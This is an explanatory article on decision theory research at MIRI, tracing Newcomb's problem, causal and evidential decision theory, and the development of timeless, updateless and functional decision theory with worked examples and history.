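# Decision theory at MIRI: from timeless decision theory to functional decision theory

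## Newcomb's problem and MIRI's reasons for studying decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Philosophers have two standard answers, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and have argued over them for decades. Between 2009 and 2020, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and others who joined the debate online tried to replace both theories. Wei Dai, who did not work at MIRI, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, published timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, and he and Nate Soares followed it with functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. All this work starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

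The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with two boxes. Box A is clear and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, putting the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Its past forecasts were right 99% of the time, and it has now gone away.

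| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the case for taking both boxes by supposing that box B has no back and a friend standing behind it can see whether the money is there. Whatever she sees, you leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only box B. Yet people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only box B nearly always leave with $1 million.

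### The two standard rules

EDT and CDT are both theories of expected utility. An agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ) · U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an act, the *oⱼ* are the possible outcomes, U(*oⱼ*) is the value the agent assigns to an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *oⱼ*) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical situation where she does *a*. Decision theorists disagree about how to construct this hypothetical situation.

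An EDT agent conditions on the act. She asks what she would expect if she learned that she had done it, and picks the act with the best answer. Writing V for the utility she ends up with and E for an expected value, she chooses the *a* that maximises

E[V | Act = a].

A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. She maximises

E[V | do(Act = a)].

The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, works on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It sets the act to *a*, cuts the arrows leading into the act, and recalculates only the variables downstream of the act.

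Conditioning and intervening can give different answers even in a simple choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditioning on her taking the $1 suggests that she had a reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Intervening changes her choice but leaves everything else as it actually is, so taking the $1 would just make her $99 poorer.

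In Newcomb's problem the EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast, so the box is 99% likely to be full if she takes one box and 1% likely to be full if she takes two:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once give the expected payoff of one-boxing as $999,000, but this is a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation when discussing FDT.) She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because at these stakes one-boxing has the higher expected payoff for an EDT agent whenever the predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time.

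For the CDT agent no arrow runs from her act to the contents of the box. Let *p* be her probability that the box is full. Neither intervention changes it:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of *p*, so she takes both. Since a competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, she usually finds box B empty.

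### The smoking lesion and the precommitment test

EDT seems to earn agents more money here, but it does worse in the smoking lesion problem, which the literature traces to Brian Skyrms's 1980 work. In this problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

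Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already observed in 1978 that cases of this kind share the structure of Newcomb's problem. If "smoke" replaces "take both boxes", "has the lesion" replaces "disposed to take both boxes", and smoking is as closely correlated with the lesion as two-boxing is with that disposition, EDT again assigns $990,000 to abstaining and $11,000 to smoking. The EDT agent therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the arterial lesion. The CDT agent smokes and is $1,000 better off than if she had abstained, whether or not she has the lesion.

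How badly this damages EDT is open to dispute. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that an agent who can feel her own craving already has the evidence it provides, so lighting the cigarette gives her no more. This "tickle defence" lets an EDT agent smoke, but it also leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells also objected that the case is contrived because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree.

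Most two-boxers hold that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem are equivalent, and that anyone who smokes ought to two-box. Yudkowsky offered a test to show that the problems differ, using chewing gum and a gene for throat abscesses in place of cigarettes and a lesion. Suppose a CDT agent can bind herself irrevocably before the problem begins. If she resolves to take one box before the predictor examines her, her resolution causes the predictor to put in the million, so she binds herself. Resolving not to smoke would not affect the lesion and would cost her $1,000, so she refuses. The two cases therefore differ by the CDT agent's own standards, which leaves room for a decision rule under which an agent one-boxes and also smokes.

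EDT agents have the opposite trouble. In a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and later earns the drinker $1,000,000; the other creates a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of past subjects who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the $1,000,000 soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the worthless one. When choosing ice cream, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking, she would have committed to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Yudkowsky put both puzzles to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them one-boxed, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate.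 He admits that four friends prove very little, but one-boxing and choosing vanilla evidently comes naturally to some people.

A defender of CDT can accept all of this. Committing early to take one box causes the box to be full, but choosing one box late does not, so an agent can consistently want to do the first and not the second. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both argue this way. The test shows that the two problems have different structures, but not that you should give up the $1,000 once the predictor has gone.

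The standard CDT explanation for why one-boxers get more money is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper wrote that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded", and the fault is not the rational agent's. Yudkowsky answers with a predictor who pays only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. That predictor does reward a style of thinking, and he thinks nobody should feel ashamed of losing to it. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. The causal theorist will still say that a forecast already made is part of her circumstances and that she can no longer affect it, and the two sides have not resolved this disagreement.

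### Why an AI institute took this up

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its original aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would entail greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, or making such systems safe for humans. It was still called the Singularity Institute when he published TDT. It took its present name after its 2012 conference, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

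A program that can rewrite its own source code can easily bind itself in advance, which humans mostly cannot do. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one, and CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. An AI running CDT that expects to meet the predictor will calculate that adding the clause "but take only box B in Newcomb's problem" causes a payoff of $1,000,000, against $1,000 for leaving its code alone. Its builders therefore cannot assume that it will keep using the decision rule they gave it. Yudkowsky concedes that he knows of no formal method for comparing the expected utility of whole decision algorithms, so the argument has to proceed one dilemma at a time.

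*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) made the fuller case, beginning with the limits of testing. Researchers once used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit on real hardware. It turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A very capable system might surprise its makers with much worse consequences, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theoretical account of why its decisions will be good in situations nobody foresaw. Giving one requires specifying what would happen if the program did something else, which is awkward because a deterministic program will do exactly one thing. EDT requires conditioning on the other acts, and the calculation is undefined if a perfectly accurate description of the program gives them probability zero.

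CDT can do badly when agents are programs, because programs can be copied. Soares and Fallenstein put two identical programs into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do worse if both defect. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the copy cooperates, a CDT agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Both copies therefore defect and get 1, each counting on the other to cooperate, which is impossible when identical programs make the same move. The same problem arises with an imperfect copy. Against an opponent whose move matches yours 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2, and an AI's own programmers, who know how it works, might well predict its move that accurately.

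Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would repair only half of the defect. Before it is copied, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate too, but a moment after the copying it will not, because it can no longer affect the copy. In general, a CDT agent modifies itself to handle predictions based on its future code but stays vulnerable to predictions based on code that somebody already has.

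Their example of this is blackmail. A researcher has a wealthy AI's original source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can patch itself so that it can never pay. If the AI would accept the patch, the researcher could work this out from the original code and would not blackmail it. But a CDT agent treats the version of itself that the researcher analyzes as causally separate from the version now deciding. It reasons that if blackmail is coming anyway, it will lose $100 million without the patch and $150 million with it. It therefore rejects the patch, and might even pay as much as $49 million to avoid it. The scenario requires an honest blackmailer who is very good at predicting what the AI will do, but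 the researcher's access to the code is not unusual, since people often steal source code.

These reasons do not assume that engineers will program CDT into a machine. Soares and Fallenstein call a literal CDT agent impractical and worry about heuristics that approximate one. In *Comment on decision theory*, written while he was on MIRI's staff, Bensinger describes an even more modest motive. He says the researchers saw the puzzles as signs of gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, and were not trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic".

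### The people and the programme

Only a few people did this work. Yudkowsky was a founder and senior researcher. Soares was a researcher who became executive director in 2015. Benja Fallenstein, a member of the research staff, wrote the institute's technical agenda with Soares. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, as the agenda is titled, lists decision theory among the problems of designing highly reliable agents. Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Soares, which brought the ideas into a philosophy journal. Dai worked outside the institute and made arguments in posts on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started.

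Most of the dates here come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. LessWrong opened in February 2009, and Dai posted the first version of UDT there on 13 August. Yudkowsky's TDT paper came out in 2010. MIRI made mathematical research its main focus in 2013. In November 2014 it opened a forum for work on agent foundations, its name for the theory of idealised reasoners. Soares and Levinstein's paper appeared in March 2017, and the FDT paper followed in October. MIRI put policy and public communication first in 2023, and in mid-2024 it parted with the team that had continued the theoretical work.

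By the time the FDT paper came out, decision theory was no longer MIRI's first priority. MIRI says that its focus on agent foundations began in 2013 and that it prioritized a more engineering-heavy set of projects from 2017 to 2020. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the projects begun in 2017, which sought a basis for alignable AI outside mainstream machine learning, had "largely failed". He was not referring to the decision theory research. The same update lists new decision theory among the year's results, including an argument against CDT by the researcher Abram Demski.

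MIRI later retreated from this work because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment technically before smarter-than-human systems arrived. The public response to ChatGPT and its successors also persuaded them that governments might agree to halt development. MIRI kept its agent foundations team through 2021 and 2022 but did not try to enlarge it. It then announced in its newsletter that the team would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that this type of research would yield significant results soon enough. They did not say that anyone had found the theories mistaken. That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. During MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee giving a personal opinion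 called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

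## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2015

Yudkowsky mentioned pieces of timeless decision theory (TDT) on LessWrong well before he explained it. He said that it handled Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but that a proper account would take a long series of posts and was not his first priority. Wei Dai saw "little hope" that it would be published soon. In August 2009, Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. A reader complained in the comments that people kept mentioning TDT as though it were real.

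Dai also asked Yudkowsky why he had not said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what you know, such as the product of two large numbers. Yudkowsky replied six days after Dai's post with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Its one-sentence version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". His own institute published the long paper in 2010.

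### Two calculators

In the paper, Yudkowsky starts with an arithmetic example. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both and trust them. You have not done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You think each calculator has a probability of 1/2 of showing 669,186.

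The probability that both calculators show that answer is 1/2, because two working calculators always give the same product. Causal diagrams of Pearl's kind give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 instead. They rest on an assumption called the Markov condition, which here implies that once you know the complete initial state of both machines, seeing one display gives you no more information about the other. That would be right if the machines were rolling dice. Yudkowsky makes the point with bets. You might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you would not pay 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because the two numbers are different.

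Yudkowsky repairs the diagram by adding a node for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from a physical process connected with it, such as one of the displays or your own sums on paper, and then you know what the other display will show. He says that our uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules of dependence and inference as our uncertainty about a cause, but he denies that this makes numbers into physical causes.

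Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed quantity and has no probability. Yudkowsky asks them to choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Any sensible person picks the first, and so treats the unknown product much like a coin toss.

### The decision as a computation

Yudkowsky then gives the agent's own decision a node of the same kind. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor works by simulation. Andy's mind runs on a computer, so the experimenters can copy it exactly. Just after 7 a.m. they copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy through the choice, and put the million in box B only if the copy takes only that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The same computation produces both choices, so the diagram has an arrow from that computation to each choice. The copy's choice then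 determines what is in box B.

A CDT agent in Andy's place intervenes on the 8 a.m. act and leaves the simulation as it was. She is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers, which is like imagining that the calculators disagree. A TDT agent intervenes on the output of the computation. In the notation of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, she picks the act *A* that maximises

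Σ_O U(*O*) · P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe).

The sum runs over outcomes *O*, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". TDT evaluates this conditional by surgery on the diagram. If the computation's output were "one box", the copy would have taken one box too and Andy would get $1,000,000. If the output were "both boxes", he would get $1,000. The TDT agent therefore takes one box.

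A predictor can forecast Andy's choice without running an exact copy of his computation. The young Gauss, told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that the total was 5,050 without doing all the additions. A predictor might find a similar short cut through Andy's reasoning. If the short cut provably gives Andy's answer, the two computations can share a node. For a predictor who is merely very reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. He admits that his reasons for this are "somewhat ad-hoc".

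The chewing-gum case has a different diagram. These are the death rates from throat abscesses:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Gum helps everyone, but people with the gene tend to chew it. Yudkowsky asks how this pattern could persist once the research is public, since a population of CDT agents would all start chewing, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene run an evidential algorithm and avoid gum, while people with the gene run another algorithm and chew. The gene influences which algorithm a person runs, but the algorithm's output has no causal effect on the gene.

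A TDT agent who intervenes on her output therefore leaves her probability *q* of having the gene unchanged. Her risk of death is 0.89*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) if she chews and 0.99*q* + 0.11(1 − *q*) if she abstains. Chewing gives the lower risk for every *q*, so she chews. Yudkowsky thinks the EDT agent who abstains makes the same kind of mistake as the CDT agent who takes both boxes. To believe that abstaining would make the gene less likely, the EDT agent has to imagine her own copy of the algorithm giving a new answer while everyone else's copies give the old one.

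In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the CDT agent compared 2*p* with 2*p* + 1 and defected. An agent who sets the output of the shared program compares only the two outcomes that can occur, in which she gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. She cooperates, and as Soares and Fallenstein point out, she does so without caring what her twin receives. Yudkowsky presents TDT's cooperation as a formal version of what the writer Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality".

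### Where TDT stops

Twins are an easy case for timeless decision theory because they are alike. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that the theory worked only when the other players' choices were a direct function of yours, either because the problem specified it or because of symmetry. If two players will each cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on their own, each player's condition refers to the other's in an infinite regress, which Yudkowsky had no general way to stop.

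A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed a counterexample to TDT. You submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. The other programs all run TDT. They know what you submitted, but each has an even chance of facing your program or another TDT program and can't tell which. If you submit CDT, a TDT program expects 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your program defects and gets 6. A TDT program would have got 5 in its place. Even a TDT agent would therefore submit CDT, and if she had to play in person, she would want to rewrite herself to use CDT. Yudkowsky found the dilemma interesting but answered that it fell outside the class of problems for which he had claimed success, because the payoffs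 available to your program depended on how it reached its decision.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if the only fact about the agent that affects the outcome is what sort of choice she makes in the decisions she faces. A problem is "action-determined" if only the acts she has already performed affect it. No agent can systematically beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor moves before the agent acts. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who works out which type of decision has the best payoff and decides that way. No agent can systematically beat her on decision-determined problems whose workings she knows, and Yudkowsky wanted TDT to be a general theory that agrees with her on those problems.

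The paper leaves that theory incomplete. Yudkowsky gives no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations, and says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. The paper also never gives the full formal algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones it because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, roughly that a choice should still look best once you know you are going to make it.

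TDT also faces a philosophical difficulty, because a deterministic program has only one possible output on a given problem. A TDT agent who considers a different output is supposing something logically impossible, which is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that she does not yet know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible, whereas a CDT agent can see the contradiction in hers while she imagines it. Experiments cannot settle the dispute, since people see only the results of the choice they make. A causal theorist might propose having some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for the CDT agent, who would find the box empty, as she expected. Yudkowsky prefers the simpler experiment of trying the other option once out of curiosity. A TDT agent could do that and find her forecast correct, but a CDT agent would have to change her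 forecast first.

### Dai's theory

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, *S*, and to a string of bits, *X*, that records all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, *Y*. If *S*, given *X*, returned *Y* instead of some other string *Z*, every program that calls *S* with input *X* would receive *Y*. The choice would also affect programs that call other code logically equivalent to *S*. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with *S* running inside it.

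The algorithm does not know which program the universe is, so it carries a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function over their possible histories, E₁, E₂ and so on. For each possible output *Y* it forms a probability distribution P_Y over those histories, and it returns the *Y* that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

The distribution P_Y comes from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai does not specify because how to handle logical uncertainty was an open problem. He also does not specify how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. UDT is thus incomplete in much the same way as TDT.

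UDT treats evidence differently from TDT. A UDT agent that sees *X* keeps its original weights on all worlds, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would discard the worlds that *X* rules out and rescale the rest. Worlds in which nothing depends on what *S* returns for *X* still don't affect the agent's choice, because they turn out the same whatever it chooses.

Dai uses an urn example to show that such an agent can still learn. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI must give the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score. The AI never updates, but works out which response to each possible history of draws would give the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could appear. The best response is the same as a Bayesian's, and is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red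 ball, 3/8 after two.

Dai's original rule picks the best output for the input the agent has received. In February 2010 he posted a correction under which the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every input it might receive, and then takes the action assigned to its actual input. The difference matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives input 1 and the other receives input 2, and each must pick option A or option B without communicating. They win $10 each if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either option, and if both break the tie alphabetically, both pick A and lose. An agent that compares policies finds that "A on 1, B on 2" and its reverse both win, while "always A" and "always B" lose. Both copies make the same comparison and break the tie between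 the winning policies in the same way, so they choose the same policy and pick different options.

### Counterfactual mugging

TDT and UDT give different answers to a problem that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, devised. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

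Dai writes this as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If the predictor is always right, the final balances are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the payer expects $5,050 and the refuser $100, which makes paying worth $4,950. A UDT agent keeps using those probabilities after she has seen the coin, so she pays. Under the same probabilities, paying costs an expected 0.5 × $100 = $50, so it is worthwhile even if the predictor is barely accurate, as long as paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

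An agent who has updated on heads refuses to pay, even if she reasons about computations as TDT requires. Setting her output to "pay" also sets the predictor's model of her to "pay", just as in Newcomb's problem. But the model's answer matters only if the coin landed tails, and she knows it landed heads. Yudkowsky had listed a version with larger stakes among the problems he could not solve. He thought the agent should pay, since an AI that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, but he had no general theory under which the agent would pay. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he acknowledged that Nesov and Dai "may have solved one such problem" with UDT.

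The argument for paying is harder to accept than the argument for one-boxing. One-boxers get a million dollars, whereas someone who pays the mugger knowingly loses $100 and can justify it only by what she would have won if the coin had landed the other way.

### Putting the two ideas together

Soares and Fallenstein separated two ideas within UDT and argued that an agent needs both. They circulated the work as a technical report in 2014, and a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version.

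The first idea is policy selection, in which an agent compares policies before looking at its situation. In their blackmail story without the patch, a CDT agent pays once the virus is out because refusing would cost more. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares "always pay" with "never pay" in advance sees that never paying prevents the release. Soares and Fallenstein argue that selecting policies can never do worse than updating first, since one available policy is to do whatever an updating agent would do. The philosopher David Gauthier had already recommended something similar in 1994.

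Policy selection alone does not protect a CDT agent from a blackmailer who already has its original source code. The agent also needs the second idea, logical counterfactuals, in which it supposes that its algorithm gives a different output everywhere it runs, including in the blackmailer's mind. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

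They tried two ways of making the combination precise. One uses a diagram like Yudkowsky's, in which the agent sets the node for its algorithm to each policy in turn and chooses the policy with the best result. But someone has to draw the diagram first, and nobody knew a general method for doing so. Such a method would have to recognise the same algorithm when it was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to handle an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

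The other way uses proofs instead of a diagram. The environment is a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent is a program A() that computes a policy. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, tries the policies in turn. It returns the first policy π for which Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that if A() = π then E() equals that outcome. In the blackmail case the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The search begins with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer's model of the agent would also refuse, so it returns "refuse".

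Soares and Fallenstein did not mind that no real computer could carry out this search in general, because they wanted to define the best policy, not write a practical program. They were more troubled by other faults. The method needs a proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome, and such a proof may not exist when chance plays a part. An agent can also do worse because it predicts well. In a game described by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

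The procedure fails worst when it evaluates a very simple program. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med. Since anything follows from a contradiction, arithmetic also proves that if the program did output Med, it would earn 3. If the search reaches Med before High, the procedure returns Med as the best policy.

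An agent that runs the procedure on itself avoids this problem. If arithmetic could prove that the agent never chooses some policy, the search would also find a proof that choosing that policy yields the best outcome, and the agent would choose it, contradicting the first proof. But this does not explain what it would mean for the simple program to have chosen High. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs and maximises expected utility given that A() = π, EDT's trouble with acts of probability zero returns. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which laws of logic should be dropped when we suppose that a program returns something it does not return, and they were not sure that the question has a meaningful answer.

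## Functional decision theory, 2017

Soares and Fallenstein had not explained what it means to suppose that a program returns something it does not return, and functional decision theory (FDT) does not include an explanation either. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent already knows what would change if her output changed, and they work out how she should choose given that knowledge.

According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a much longer draft of the paper before "Cheating Death in Damascus", which grew out of material they cut from that draft. The theory is named for the idea that an agent implements a function from goals and observations to actions. This description also fits an agent who randomises, if one of her inputs is a random number.

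An FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of her own computation, as in TDT, and does not condition on what she has observed, as in UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's corrected UDT, but their paper presents one in which she chooses an action because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents, such as the one where two copies must pick different options without communicating.

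### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of two distant calculators doing the same sum. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If the function's output had been different, both systems would have behaved differently.

The match does not depend on the history that calculators on Earth share, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and their calculators would still agree. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different, so her writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be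 pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has some representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is accurate, the forecast and the choice depend on the same function. Errors weaken this dependence but do not remove it. The arterial lesion in the smoking problem contains no representation of the agent's reasoning. An FDT agent therefore imagines that a different choice would change the forecast but not the lesion, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking problem.

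In the smoking case, the lesion changes what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it at −$1. The two groups run FDT on different inputs, and the agent cannot tell which group she is in. If she has the lesion with probability *p*, then choosing "smoke" as the output for people who like smoking gains her *p* × $1,000 and does not change her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the dilemma "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

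### The rule

An FDT agent chooses her action as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is her probability distribution over everything in her model of the world, including the outputs of mathematical functions she has not computed. G is a graph of what depends on what. The letter x stands for her observations and a for an action. V is the utility she ends up with, E gives its expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the action for which that value is highest. The *do* operator works as it does in CDT.

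FDT(P, G, x) appears twice, with different meanings. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. Inside the *do* operator, it is a variable in her model that stands for the output of the calculation she is performing. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs there to mark the difference. Her model therefore contains a name for a calculation that uses the model itself. They regard this as harmless because the logician Stephen Kleene showed how to build structures that contain accurate representations of themselves, and because the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value beforehand.

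The CDT rule in the same notation is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. They also use observations differently. A CDT agent who observes y conditions on it. An FDT agent who observes y rather than x intervenes on the node FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x), so she can respond to evidence without ruling out worlds in which she would have seen something else.

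FDT's decision rule takes the graph G as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that a satisfactory one is possible within Pearl's framework, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Until someone solves it, FDT's recommendation in each dilemma depends on how a theorist draws the graph.

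The graph is easy to draw for exact copies but hard to draw for people who merely think alike. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow FDT, they say, she will vote, because the others will reason as she does. She will also go to the gym today if she values fitness enough, because next week's decision will be just like this one. Both conclusions assume the decisions are similar enough to share a node. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

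Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished draft that defends FDT and its relatives, replies that FDT is no less formal than CDT when causal theorists treat their own counterfactuals as self-evident, as they often have. This is fair against some versions of CDT but not against the one built on Pearl's work. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their own rule has shakier philosophical foundations than that version.

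### Supposing the impossible

Like a TDT agent, an FDT agent has to reason about counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They take some comfort from the fact that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false.

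Yudkowsky and Soares considered a way to avoid having the agent suppose that her decision function gives a different output from the one it actually gives, which is logically impossible. She would instead ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, and then imitate the best one. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the function she actually uses, which is the one that compares the alternatives. She would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting that function as if it behaved like another, which requires the same impossible supposition.

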